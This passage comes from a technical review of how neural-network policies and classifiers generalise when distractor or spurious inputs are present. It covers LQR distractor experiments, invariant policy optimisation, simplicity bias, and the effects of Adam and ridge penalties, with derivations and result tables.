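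The experiments compared NatureCNN, IMPALA and IMPALA-LARGE, a version of IMPALA with more residual blocks. IMPALA-LARGE generalised best and NatureCNN worst, the same order earlier researchers had found in CoinRun. The artificial images contain no recognisable objects, so the better networks' advantage here can't come from recognising things like walls or enemies more accurately.

Song and colleagues then removed the signal half. An agent that sees only the distractor can't learn a rule that works in every environment, but it can memorise how to read the distractor in each training environment. With Swimmer as the underlying task, the networks that had generalised best memorised least. With LQR, the differences were more extreme:

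| Network | Approximate number of weights | Environments memorised | Environments not memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 600,000 | 30 | 50 |
| IMPALA | 622,000 | 2 | 5 |
| IMPALA-LARGE | 823,000 | – | 2 |

The largest network memorised the least, so the number of weights doesn't determine how much a network memorises. Song and colleagues interpret this as evidence of implicit regularisation, probably from the residual blocks.

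The result may also just mean that the larger networks were harder to train on this task. IMPALA-LARGE did not fit even two environments, so this test can't show which of several good fits its training would favour. The task itself did not limit the networks to so few environments. Half of an 84 × 84 image has 3,528 pixels in each colour channel, and the deconvolutional networks were linear. If n = 10 and the images from different environments are linearly independent, even a linear policy reading one channel could fit about 350 environments.

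The plots for these LQR runs cover 2.5 million training steps. Longer runs and a separately tuned learning rate for each network would help to show whether a network tends not to memorise or is just training slowly. A more direct test would leave both halves visible, train all the networks to the same reward and then replace only the distractor half. The drop in reward would measure how much each network relied on that half.

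The matching order in the generalisation and memorisation tests is suggestive, but it comes from only three networks. These networks differ in depth, pooling and residual connections, and no comparison replaces a layer with an equivalent product of layers. The memorisation test therefore provides little evidence about factorised policies.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game that generates its levels automatically and rewards the agent for reaching a coin. Song and colleagues used it to test whether larger fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, also generalise better in a more realistic setting. They shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels and flattened each into a list of 3,072 numbers. Unlike in the artificial tasks, the layout changes between levels and the relevant objects move within the image, so a policy can't solve this problem by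 ignoring a fixed set of inputs.

Deeper and wider networks did better here too, but Song and colleagues trained them on an unlimited supply of levels drawn from the same population as the test levels. This makes the result difficult to interpret as reduced overfitting. A larger network may do better because it learns the game better, even if it is no more likely than a smaller one to learn a policy that generalises when several fit a limited set of levels equally well.

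A second experiment did limit the training set, to 100 levels. Song and colleagues trained 16 large networks on it, most of them designed for image classification. Thirteen reached a training reward of 10.0, to the nearest half point, but their rewards on unseen levels ranged from 3.0 to 6.5. AlexNet-v2 and CifarNet scored 3.0, ResNet-v2-50 scored 5.5 and Inception-ResNet-v2 scored 6.5. An attention-based network, included to test whether the difficulty lay in reasoning about relations between objects, reached 9.0 in training but only 2.5 on unseen levels.

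This is the nonlinear experiment that comes closest to showing implicit regularisation, because many of the networks performed equally well in training but very differently afterwards. Something about the architecture or its training favoured policies that transferred better. But the networks differ in so many ways that we can't tell from the results which feature was responsible. Bigger networks also weren't always better, since ResNet-v2-101 scored 5.0, slightly below the smaller ResNet-v2-50.

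Song and colleagues also tried to predict generalisation in CoinRun from margins. The network gives each possible action a score, and the margin is the score of the action taken minus the highest score among the alternatives. A large margin means small changes to the scores won't change the choice. Multiplying all the scores by ten would also multiply the margin by ten, so researchers divide the margin by some measure of the network's weights.

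They tried three such measures. One combined the layers' spectral norms with sums of absolute weights, another was the distance the weights had moved from their starting values, and the third combined spectral norms with that distance. Some normalisation was necessary because the raw norms generally kept growing even after performance had levelled off. The normalised margins stabilised during training. But the weight measures grew so quickly with network size that the average normalised margin fell steadily as networks got bigger, even though bigger networks performed better on unseen levels.

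## Do methods that compare training environments do better?

Averaging the cost over the training environments discards information about which observations came from which environment, which could help. Methods that keep this information can test whether an input has the same relation to the right action in every environment, which plain factorisation does not do. Methods that use this test have beaten factorised policies in most published tests on the LQR distractor problem. In the most detailed comparison, however, the choice of optimiser may explain the advantage better than the comparison of environments does.

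### One rule for every environment

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation for supervised learning in 2019. Their model has a representation, which turns the input into features, and a predictor, which turns the features into an answer. They look for a representation for which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment.

For example, suppose the right action is −s and the signal equals s in both training environments, while a single distractor input equals s in the first and −s in the second. If the representation passes on only the signal, multiplying it by −1 is optimal in both environments. If it passes on only the distractor, the best multiplier is −1 in the first environment and 1 in the second, so no single multiplier is optimal in both.

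Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, carried this idea over to reinforcement learning. Write Jᵢ for the cost in environment i, K1 for the representation and K2 for the action rule. Their method, IPO, looks for the pair with the lowest total cost

J₁(K2K1) + … + Jₘ(K2K1),

subject to the condition that, for every i, no other rule on top of K1 would have a lower cost than K2 in environment i. The intention is that K1 will keep the causes of successful actions and drop features that merely accompany them. This only works if the training environments vary enough to expose the accidental features, and Sonar and colleagues leave guarantees for new environments to future work.

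The condition is hard to enforce directly because it puts one optimisation problem inside another. IPO replaces it with a game, following a method that Kartik Ahuja and colleagues developed for supervised learning. Each environment has its own action rule, and the agent acts on the average of these rules. IPO updates the rules in turn, adjusting environment i's rule to lower the cost of the average policy in environment i while keeping the other rules fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of rules for which changing any one environment's rule alone cannot lower the average policy's cost in that environment. Under mild assumptions, the equilibria of this game are exactly the invariant policies.

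IPO can either update K1 periodically or fix it at the identity. If K1 is fixed, the action rules read the observation directly, so they, rather than K1, have to learn which inputs to ignore.

### Every exact fit is already invariant

In the distractor problem, the invariance condition is much weaker than it seems, because any policy that fits every training environment exactly can satisfy it, however much that policy depends on the distractors. Suppose K is such a policy, so KOᵢ equals the optimal policy P for each i. Let the representation be K itself and the action rule be "output the representation unchanged". This rule has the lowest possible cost in every training environment, so the condition holds.

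The minimum-norm policy is one such fit. In the scalar example, it outputs −s in both training environments, and so does the ideal policy. Any objective that depends only on a policy's outputs in those environments therefore gives the two the same score.

The game has the same limitation. When the representation is fixed, each environment can move the average policy anywhere by changing its own rule enough. The average at an equilibrium must therefore be optimal in every training environment, and any policy that fits all of them exactly meets that condition.

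Training might still reach a better equilibrium than ordinary gradient descent does, but with plain gradient steps it doesn't. Let Gᵢ be the gradient of Jᵢ at the average policy. Since environment i's rule makes up 1/m of the average, its own gradient is Gᵢ/m, and a step of size η changes the average by

−(η/m²)Gᵢ.

This is gradient descent on a single matrix, using one environment at a time. If it reaches an exact fit, its trained part is the minimum-norm policy, whatever the order of the environments. Only the untrained component differs, because it comes from the average of the m starting matrices. If their entries are independent, averaging divides their variance by m, but starting a single matrix at smaller values gives the same benefit.

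The same reasoning applies to the version with a learned linear representation, which is a factorised policy. When the fit is exact, its trained part is the same as in ordinary two-layer training, and its untrained part has the same form.

### Results on the distractor problem

Sonar and colleagues compared IPO with two baselines on LQR, using code that Song and Neyshabur had shared with them. The state and the action each had 20 components, and the signal map was a random 20 × 20 orthogonal matrix. The first baseline was a single matrix trained on the combined cost of all the training environments, and the second was a two-layer product with 200 hidden units. IPO's learned representation also had 200 outputs. The oracle in the table below receives the true state.

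With 1,000 distractor inputs, the average costs in new environments over 10 random seeds were as follows, with standard deviations after the ± signs:

| Training environments | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single matrix | 97.7 ± 5.4 | 90.0 ± 9.2 | 82.6 ± 4.3 | 78.6 ± 5.4 | 68.8 ± 3.9 |
| Two layers | 86.2 ± 3.0 | 75.3 ± 4.4 | 69.4 ± 1.8 | 64.5 ± 1.9 | 51.4 ± 1.0 |
| IPO, fixed representation | 78.8 ± 3.5 | 64.8 ± 2.3 | 57.7 ± 1.0 | 52.3 ± 1.8 | 43.2 ± 1.1 |
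| IPO, learned representation | 71.3 ± 2.1 | 62.7 ± 2.4 | 57.8 ± 1.0 | 53.9 ± 1.1 | 45.3 ± 0.45 |
| Oracle | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

Factorising clearly helped here. With ten environments, the two-layer policy closed 47% of the gap between the single matrix and the oracle, and IPO with a fixed representation closed 70%. With two environments, they closed 18% and 29%. Learning the representation lowered IPO's cost with two or three environments but slightly raised it with five or ten.

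Sonar and colleagues then fixed the number of training environments at five and varied the number of distractor inputs:

| Distractor inputs | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single matrix | 46.3 ± 2.4 | 70.3 ± 4.5 | 78.6 ± 5.4 | 88.7 ± 5.6 | 94.7 ± 8.2 |
| Two layers | 36.3 ± 0.5 | 54.3 ± 2.0 | 64.5 ± 1.9 | 71.6 ± 2.0 | 79.1 ± 3.4 |
| IPO, fixed representation | 42.5 ± 2.0 | 50.8 ± 1.1 | 52.3 ± 1.8 | 55.0 ± 1.7 | 59.4 ± 2.2 |
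| IPO, learned representation | 38.5 ± 0.6 | 48.0 ± 1.1 | 53.9 ± 1.1 | 58.1 ± 1.5 | 62.0 ± 1.6 |
| Oracle | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

IPO's cost grew much more slowly with the number of distractor inputs, but with 100 the two-layer policy did better than either version of IPO. Sonar and colleagues describe IPO as significantly better in this experiment and don't discuss the exception. With 100 distractor inputs, six environments are enough to single out the ideal policy, so the training data leave little room for a method's bias towards certain policies to affect the result. With 1,000 distractor inputs, it takes 51 environments.

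### Why are all the costs so high?

All of these costs are far above what a single matrix should achieve if plain gradient descent trains it from zero to an exact fit, which produces the minimum-norm policy. The oracle's cost of 32.1 matches a system in which A is 0.99 times an orthogonal matrix, as in Song and colleagues' experiments, and the cost is summed over 20 independent starting directions. Under the same assumptions, with 1,000 distractor inputs, the minimum-norm policy's cost should be about 35.5 with two training environments, 32.8 with five and 32.3 with ten. IPO's cost with ten environments was 43.2, well above the minimum-norm policy's predicted cost with two.

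Most of the measured costs must therefore come from something other than the minimum-norm policy's dependence on distractors. Large initial weights or unfinished training could explain them, but Sonar and colleagues report neither the weight initialisation nor the costs in the training environments. They call the first baseline "gradient descent", but they trained every policy with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.001 for the baselines and 0.0005 for IPO.

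Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so early in training every weight moves by about the same amount per step. Plain gradient descent moves the signal weights further because their gradients are larger. Adam largely removes this difference, and there are 50 times as many distractor inputs as signal inputs.

The effect on the signal's share of the response is easy to estimate if the weights start near zero and all move by equal steps. A block of q inputs that carries the whole state then contributes to the action in proportion to √q, provided every step has the right sign for that environment. The signal's steps do, so its contribution is proportional to √n. A distractor weight's combined gradient adds up m contributions with random signs, so its step agrees only weakly with what any one environment needs. This reduces the distractor's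 contribution to √(p/m). The signal's share is therefore

√n / (√n + √(p/m)),

which is 24% with five environments, 20 signal inputs and 1,000 distractor inputs. Plain gradient descent would give it at least 83%.

In IPO with a fixed representation, Adam rescales each environment's rule before IPO averages them. All m rules take the same steps on the signal weights. On a distractor weight their steps are equally large but have random signs, so they mostly cancel in the average. The distractor's contribution falls to √p/m, and the signal's share rises to

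√n / (√n + √p/m),

or 41% with five environments. Under Adam, the averaging works like a vote on the direction of each weight, and the environments agree only about the signal.

A rough cost estimate follows if each policy takes these equal steps until its response in the training environments has the right average strength:

| Training environments | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
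| Single matrix, measured | 97.7 | 90.0 | 82.6 | 78.6 | 68.8 |
| Single matrix, equal-step estimate | 109 | 98 | 92 | 88 | 79 |
| IPO with fixed representation, measured | 78.8 | 64.8 | 57.7 | 52.3 | 43.2 |
| IPO with fixed representation, equal-step estimate | 86 | 69 | 61 | 56 | 48 |
| Minimum-norm policy, estimate | 35.5 | 33.9 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 32.3 |

The equal-step estimates are all within about 15% of the measured costs, and they reproduce IPO's advantage. They are slightly too high, perhaps because they ignore later corrections in training. With 100 distractor inputs, those corrections matter much more, and the estimate for the single matrix is far too high (78 against a measured 46.3). The agreement at larger sizes makes Adam the most likely cause of the high costs, but doesn't prove it.

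Adam may also explain why the two-layer policy did better than the single matrix. Adam's steps in the first layer have the same bias towards the distractors. But the output layer acts on the observation through the first layer's random starting weights, so equal-sized steps in the output layer change the end-to-end policy roughly in proportion to the original gradient, plus some random noise. This part of the update therefore gives the signal about the same share as plain gradient descent would. If this explanation is right, factorising helped here by partly undoing a distortion that Adam introduced.

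Rerunning the first baseline with plain gradient descent from zero would be an easy test of this explanation. If the baseline's cost fell close to the minimum-norm estimate, the published comparison would be better evidence about how to use Adam on this problem than about invariance or factorisation.

Sonar and colleagues also tested IPO on two tasks with nonlinear policies, using PPO to train both IPO and the baseline. In the first task, an agent in a small grid world had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agent trained with red and green keys, encoded in its observations as 0 and 1, and was then tested with grey keys, encoded as 5. Both methods earned a reward of 0.94 in training. With grey keys, IPO earned 0.85 ± 0.03 and ordinary PPO earned 0.80 ± 0.12, so the clearer benefit was that IPO's results varied less between runs. In the second task, a simulated robot had to open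 doors with stiffer hinges than it had trained on. IPO succeeded slightly more often at every level of friction, but at all except the lowest level the difference was smaller than the standard deviation between the five runs. Neither task included a factorised baseline.

### Matching observations that need the same actions

Policy similarity embeddings, a method from 2021, compare environments one pair of observations at a time. They start from a measure of distance between observations x and y, which may come from different environments. If the dynamics are deterministic, the distance satisfies

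d(x, y) = ‖a(x) − a(y)‖ + γ d(x′, y′),

where a(x) is the optimal action at x, x′ is the observation that follows it, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Two observations are close if the best actions are similar now and remain similar afterwards. What the observations look like doesn't matter.

In the LQR distractor problem, this distance depends only on the underlying states. With the dynamics and costs that Song and colleagues used, the optimal action is 0.61 times as long as the state, and each step shrinks the state to 38% of its length. If x comes from state s and y from state s̃, adding up the series gives

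d(x, y) = 0.61 ‖s − s̃‖ / (1 − 0.38γ).

Observations of the same state in two environments are therefore at distance zero, however different their distractors are. Training then adds a contrastive loss, which pulls the representations of similar observations together and pushes those of dissimilar ones apart. In a factorised policy, K1 can serve as the representation. A simple version of the pulling term for two environments is

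‖K1(O₁ − O₂)‖²,

which is zero when K1 gives the same output for the same state in both. The signal cancels in O₁ − O₂, so the term penalises K1 only for responding differently to the two distractor maps.

Computing the distance requires knowing the optimal actions in the training environments, which the factorised baseline isn't given. In LQR, the trainer can calculate those actions from the true state, but harder tasks first require a good policy for each training environment.

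The method's developers reported better generalisation on LQR with spurious correlations, on a jumping game that the agent sees as pixels and on simulated control tasks with visual distractions. Their LQR problem is harder than the original because it multiplies the signal by 0.1. The minimum-norm policy then has much less reason to use the signal. If the distractor maps are orthogonal, the signal's share of the response falls from m/(m + 1) to

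0.01m / (1 + 0.01m),

or from 67% to 2% with two training environments. A factorised policy that ends near the minimum-norm solution should therefore do badly, even with small starting weights and plain gradient descent.

The added loss can't correct this by itself. The minimum-norm policy's output is the same function of the state in both environments, so a first layer that computes this output already has a pulling term of zero. Such a layer also separates different states exactly as well as the ideal policy's output does. If training starts at or near zero, follows plain gradients and fits both environments exactly, it still ends with the minimum-norm weights, however strong the added loss is. Any improvement must come from how training reaches its solution or from details such as the optimiser and the starting weights.

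More environments help in a different way, because each new distractor map adds constraints that the minimum-norm policy must also satisfy. Generating extra distractor maps at random would therefore address the ambiguity directly. Sonar and colleagues suggest something similar for their grid world, where a program could automatically create environments with new key colours.

### When no single model fits every environment

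In the distractor problem, the ideal policy fits every environment, but so do many other policies. Xu and colleagues instead study a case where the best model for one environment is wrong for the next. Training on pooled data then produces a model that relies on a spurious pattern, even with unlimited data, and comparing environments can avoid this.

In this matrix-sensing problem, the unknown matrix in environment i is C + Sᵢ. The shared part C has low rank, and all its non-zero singular values equal 1. The spurious part Sᵢ changes strength, and possibly sign, between environments but acts within the same few directions. The aim is to recover C alone. The model is a two-layer product, K = K1ᵀK1, whose output layer is the transpose of its first. K1 starts as the identity multiplied by a small number α.

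Each training step uses a batch of measurements from one randomly chosen environment. If the batch is large enough to make measurement error negligible, the step is

K1 ← K1 − ηK1(K1ᵀK1 − C − Sᵢ).

Suppose C and Sᵢ each act on a single direction, and the two directions are perpendicular. Let r be the size of K1's response to the shared direction, q the size of its response to the spurious direction, and sᵢ the spurious strength in environment i. A step multiplies r by 1 + η(1 − r²) and q by 1 + η(sᵢ − q²).

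In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, sᵢ is either 1 − D or 1 + D with equal probability, so its average is 1 for any spread D. With D = 10 and a step size of 0.05, the multipliers for a small q are 0.55 and 1.55. Their average is 1.05, the same as the multiplier for the shared direction r, but one step of each kind multiplies q by 0.55 × 1.55 ≈ 0.85. After 100 steps with equal numbers of each, q has shrunk to about 0.03% of its starting value, while r has grown about 130-fold. Although q shrinks in a typical run, its average across runs still rises because of a few runs with unusually many upward steps.

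Pooled training mixes the environments in each batch. This averages the spurious strengths within each step, so q grows by a factor of 1.05 per step, as r does. Xu and colleagues prove that pooled training approaches the sum of the shared and spurious parts when the average spurious part is as strong as the shared part. Small steps have a similar effect, because the gain from one environment and the loss from another nearly cancel, leaving only the average.

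For a typical q to shrink, (1 + η)² − η²D² must be below 1, so D must exceed √(1 + 2/η). That threshold is 6.4 at a step size of 0.05, but in the simulations the change occurred at a spread of around 5. The lower value makes sense if training stops soon after the shared part is learned, because with D = 5, q grows only 16-fold on a typical run in the time r needs to grow a thousandfold.

The proof that sequential training recovers C needs several further assumptions:

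- The shared and spurious directions are nearly perpendicular, as low-dimensional random subspaces of a large space usually are.
- The spurious directions stay almost separate from one another. When environments mix them strongly, Xu and colleagues find that recovery can fail.
- Each batch has enough measurements to determine low-rank matrices accurately.
- The spurious strengths vary a lot compared with their average, but not so much that a step causes the weights to explode.

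The theorem uses an extremely demanding form of the last assumption. Let B be an upper bound on the size of the spurious strengths, and let V be a lower bound on their variance divided by one plus the size of their mean. The theorem requires a step size between 24/V and 1/(64B). That range is empty unless V is more than 1,536 times B. Since the variance can't exceed B², the largest spurious strengths must be more than about 1,500 times as strong as the shared signal. The simulations show the effect at a spread of about 5, so the theorem establishes that the mechanism can work, but its conditions are much stricter than necessary.

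This mechanism is weak in Song and colleagues' distractor problem. It requires successive environments to push the same weights in conflicting directions, but when there are many more distractor inputs than state variables, two random distractor maps barely overlap. A training step in one environment therefore hardly changes the policy's response to another environment's distractor, so there is little oscillation to suppress that response.

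Xu and colleagues conjecture that differences between environments and randomness in the order of training are both indispensable, but that overparameterisation may not be. This is plausible if overparameterisation means a wide hidden layer, since the calculation above works with one hidden unit for each direction. But the product form does matter in this example. A single weight k on the spurious direction would follow

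k ← k + η(sᵢ − k),

where each environment adds to the weight instead of multiplying it. With D = 10 and a step size of 0.05, k would fluctuate around the average spurious strength of 1, with a standard deviation of about 1.6, and would never settle at zero.

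## What happens when the nuisance input is the easier one to learn?

The minimum-norm policy takes m/(m+1) of its action from the signal when the signal and the distractors have the same size and reveal the state equally well. In real problems, a distractor may be larger than the signal, more accurate, or related to the right action by a simpler rule, and a preference for simple policies can then favour the distractor.

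### Larger distractors

In the scalar example, suppose that every distractor input is κ times as large as the signal. Fitting environment i now requires c + κdᵢ = −1. If a share α of the action comes from the signal, then c = −α and each trained distractor weight is −(1 − α)/κ. The sum of squared weights is

α² + m(1 − α)²/κ²,

which is lowest at

α = m/(m + κ²).

If a distractor is κ times as large, the gradient on its weight is κ times as large, and each unit of that weight also changes the action κ times as much.

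The ℓ1 norm, α + m(1 − α)/κ, is linear in α, so its minimum is at one end of α's range. The minimum uses the signal alone (α = 1) if m is greater than κ and the distractors alone (α = 0) if m is less than κ.

| Distractor scale κ | Signal's share, 2 environments | Signal's share, 10 environments | Environments for a 90% share | Environments for ℓ1 to select the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 95% | 99% | 1 | 1 |
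| 1 | 67% | 91% | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 18% | 53% | 81 | 4 |
| 10 | 2% | 9% | 900 | 11 |

With κ = 3 and two training environments, the minimum-norm policy has an expected cost of 0.33 in an unseen environment, compared with 0.056 when the scales are equal and 0.5 for a policy that does nothing. Writing K as a product of full matrices doesn't help, because small initial layers still lead to the minimum-norm solution.

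An elementwise product, which favours a small ℓ1 norm, can do much better or worse than the minimum-norm policy. With κ = 3, two layers and a starting value of 0.0001, it takes 76% of its action from the signal after training in four environments, compared with 31% for the minimum-norm policy. After training in two environments, it takes only 2%, compared with 18%. A stronger preference for sparse policies therefore helps only if the sparsest policy is the right one.

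Rescaling the inputs to fix this problem has a drawback if we do it the usual way, by dividing each input by its standard deviation over all the training data. Each distractor is zero in most environments, so its standard deviation is small and the division enlarges it. In its own environment it ends up √m times as large as the signal, and the formula then gives the signal a share of one half for any number of environments. With ten environments and equal original scales, standardising would reduce the signal's share from 91% to 50%.

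### More accurate distractors

Suppose the scales are equal again, but the signal now has independent noise with variance 0.1. Each distractor still equals s exactly in its own environment. The only way to reach zero training cost is to put a weight of −1 on every training distractor and none on the signal. Implicit regularisation selects among policies that fit equally well, so it can't make the policy use the signal here. Adding environments doesn't help either, because each has its own perfectly accurate distractor.

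With ten environments, training a single matrix from zero still passes through better policies before it reaches the final one, so stopping early would help a lot. The matrix puts most of its weight on the signal at first. If we add the ten costs together and follow the gradient flow, the signal weight reaches −0.81 after 0.4 units of time. It then shrinks slowly to −0.1 at time 25, as the policy replaces the noisy signal with the distractors.

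The matrix version is less extreme because the environments share their distractor inputs. A policy can recover the state perfectly from the distractors alone only when mn is at most p, which allows up to ten environments at the sizes in Song and colleagues' main text. With more environments, the distractor maps conflict, and the policy must use the signal or accept some error.

### A preference for linear rules

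Most of the evidence on distractors that follow a simpler rule than the signal comes from supervised learning, and none of the experiments below trained a control policy. In that literature, the signal is usually called a core feature and the distractor a spurious feature. Simplicity bias is the tendency to use simple features even when more complex ones would predict equally well.

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves an extreme form of this bias. In the paper's data, a single threshold on one input separates two classes. Other inputs also separate them, but only with more than one threshold. For instance, an input might be 0 in one class and −1 or +1 in the other. The inputs are independent given the class.

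Morwani and colleagues consider an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, trained in the rich regime. If gradient flow converges and some technical conditions hold, the final network depends only on the input that predicts the class by a linear rule, however many other informative inputs there are. The theorem also requires that input to lie at least 1 away from the threshold in both classes, so it doesn't show that the network would still rely on the input if its scale were smaller.

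They used the pretrained image network ResNet-50 to turn each image into 2,048 features, then trained a network with 100 hidden units on those features. They looked for a few directions in the features that determined this network's answers. To test them, they made artificial inputs that combined one image's components along those directions with everything else from another image. The table shows how often the network's answer matched each image's label.

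| Dataset | Directions kept | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Label of the image supplying those directions | Label of the image supplying the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class Imagenette | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% |

The task in Waterbirds is to classify a photographed bird as a land bird or a water bird, and the background usually matches the bird. Each MNIST-CIFAR input joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. A second network trained without the directions the first one used was also accurate, so the first had ignored useful information. Training in the lazy regime gave similar results, and six directions were enough on Waterbirds.

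These figures show that the networks used few directions, but not that those directions encoded the nuisance. On Waterbirds, three directions could encode the bird, the background or a mixture. A linear policy can express only linear rules, so the bias towards linear rules over nonlinear ones matters mainly for nonlinear policies.

### Gradient descent and Adam

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient descent with Adam and found that the optimiser that produced simpler solutions coped worse with shift. This suggests that simple solutions do not generally ignore nuisances.

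Their theory uses two informative inputs. One class forms a single cluster to the left, and the other forms two clusters to the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below. A straight boundary that uses only the horizontal input separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent and uses both inputs. They prove that gradient flow on a network with one hidden ReLU layer learns the straight kind, using only the horizontal input. Sign descent, which is Adam without its running averages, learns a bent boundary that uses both inputs. It moves every weight by the same amount, so it also uses inputs with small gradients. The proof assumes unlimited data, a fixed output layer and a loss that is linear in the output.

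They then tested stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of data, against Adam on data with spurious features:

- In the patch task, images of the digit 0 had a red 2 × 2 patch in the corner, and images of 1 and 2 had a green one. The test images had the colours swapped.
- In the MNIST-CIFAR task, the photograph always determined the label, while the digit agreed with it 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over the four combinations of label and digit.
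- In the Boolean task, the label depended on a complicated function of eight inputs, and a single other input had a correlation of 0.9 with it. After training, they refitted the last layer to measure how well the network's features could predict each of these.

| Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with patch colours swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
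| The same, after refitting the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Boolean task, correlation with the core function | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Boolean task, correlation with the spurious input | 0.78 | 0.36 |

In the patch task, the network trained with SGD agreed with a purely linear model on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the network trained with Adam. The simpler learner therefore depended more on the patch. Adam's advantage has limits, since its 14.2% is still far below the 50% that guessing would achieve. Refitting the last layer greatly improved both networks, so they had learned useful features of the photograph but made little use of them. Vasudeva and colleagues don't claim that Adam is always better, and they note that simplicity bias can help on data that resembles the training data.

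The result seems to conflict with the LQR comparison by Sonar and colleagues, where Adam probably increased the dependence on distractors. The scalar example shows how both can happen. If every weight moves by equal steps, the signal and a distractor contribute in the ratio 1 to κ, so the signal's share is 1/(1 + κ) for any number of environments. This exceeds the minimum-norm share, m/(m + κ²), exactly when κ is greater than m. The signal's share with two environments is:

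| Distractor scale κ | Minimum ℓ1 norm | Minimum-norm policy | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100% | 95% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 18% | 25% |
| 10 | 0% | 2% | 9% |

Equal steps limit the advantage of a few inputs with strong gradients, such as the coloured patch, which covers only four pixels. In the LQR problem, equal steps favoured the distractor because it was spread over so many inputs. This calculation is for a linear policy, so it can only suggest an explanation for the image results. But it shows that an optimiser's effect on nuisance inputs depends on how the nuisance is spread over those inputs in the data.

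### Small norms in noisy regression

Ridge regression makes the preference for small weights explicit by adding λ times the sum of squared weights to the average squared error. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse how this penalty affects a model's use of a distractor when the target depends only on the signal and noise. They measure this use by keeping an example's distractor, replacing its signal with an independent one, and calculating the covariance between the model's new prediction and the original target. The covariance is zero if the model ignores the distractor.

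With enough data and no penalty, they find that linear regression learns no dependence on the distractor on average. The signal and the distractor are correlated but not interchangeable, so the regression can separate their effects. Penalising the sum of squared weights makes the regression depend on the distractor, because sharing weight between correlated inputs reduces that sum.

A case with two numbers shows the size of the effect. Let the target equal a signal with variance 1, and let the distractor have a correlation of 0.9 with the signal and be κ times as large. With unlimited data and λ = 0.1, ridge regression gives:

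| Distractor scale κ | Weight on signal | Distractor weight × κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

Without the penalty, the distractor's weight would be zero in every row. If the correlation were perfect, even a tiny penalty would give the distractor a share of about κ²/(1 + κ²), as in the minimum-norm policy with one environment.

Choosing λ with a validation set, as is usual, doesn't avoid the problem. Bombari and Mondelli prove that if the data are plentiful and the signal inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances, the λ with the lowest error on data like the training data lies in a range where increasing λ still increases dependence on the distractor. A distractor that correlates with the signal helps prediction as long as the correlation lasts, so some reliance on it lowers the error on a validation set drawn from the training environments.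 Very large penalties reduce the dependence again, but only because they shrink all the predictions.

The bound on this dependence is looser when the distractor has more variance along the direction where it varies most. It tightens if the distractor still varies widely when the signal is held fixed, as measured along the direction where this remaining variation is smallest. In an experiment with photographs of boats and trucks, spreading the background's variation more evenly over its directions made the model depend less on the background, but its error on ordinary test images rose.

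The second property connects this analysis to the distractor problem. For a fixed state, the distractor changes only between environments. With m random distractor maps, these changes span n(m − 1) of the p distractor directions, or all of them once m reaches 1 + p/n. The ideal policy becomes the only exact fit at the same threshold. Below it, the distractor is completely predictable from the signal in some directions, so the guarantee for unpenalised regression doesn't apply and the preference for small norms matters.

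Overparameterisation can act like a penalty even when λ is zero. Bombari and Mondelli study random-feature models, which pass the inputs through a wide, fixed random layer with a nonlinear function and train only the output weights. They prove that such a model's predictions approach those of ridge regression, with an effective penalty of

(2d/N) × (nonlinear part of the function)/(linear part),

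where d is the number of signal inputs, which equals the number of distractor inputs, and N is the number of training examples. The two parts are the sums of squared coefficients in a standard polynomial expansion. With 400 signal inputs and 2,000 examples, Tanh gives an effective penalty of about 0.05, and the model clearly depends on the distractor. A nearly linear function gives about 0.005 and almost no dependence.

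The theorem applies only to nonlinear functions, but its formula goes to zero as the function becomes linear, so it gives no reason to expect that widening a linear factorised policy would add this kind of penalty.

### Does early dependence fade?

A model that learns an easy distractor first may stop using it later. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) solve a case where this happens. Their data form two clusters, and the same linear rule determines the labels in both. The direction from one cluster to the other predicts 90% of the labels, so it serves as the distractor. They train a linear classifier with SGD, using each example once.

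The classifier first aligns with the direction between the clusters, because the inputs vary most along it. It later turns towards the true rule and ends almost perfectly aligned with it. With the paper's settings and 1,000 inputs, the first stage has a timescale of about 124 examples and the second about 20,000. A model that stopped training between the two stages would get most labels right by relying on the direction between the clusters rather than the true rule.

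*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) reaches a less hopeful conclusion for two-layer networks that train repeatedly on a fixed dataset. Early in training, a spurious feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to the feature's squared size times its correlation with the label. For example, suppose two classes are equally common, and a spurious feature three times as large as the core feature appears in 95% of one class and 5% of the other. The spurious feature's contribution then grows about eight times as fast as the core feature's.

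They also prove a bound for the point where the network has finished learning an approximately linear function. For a typical example, the core feature's contribution is then at most about

√2 × (spurious feature's noise ÷ its size)/(core feature's noise ÷ its size).

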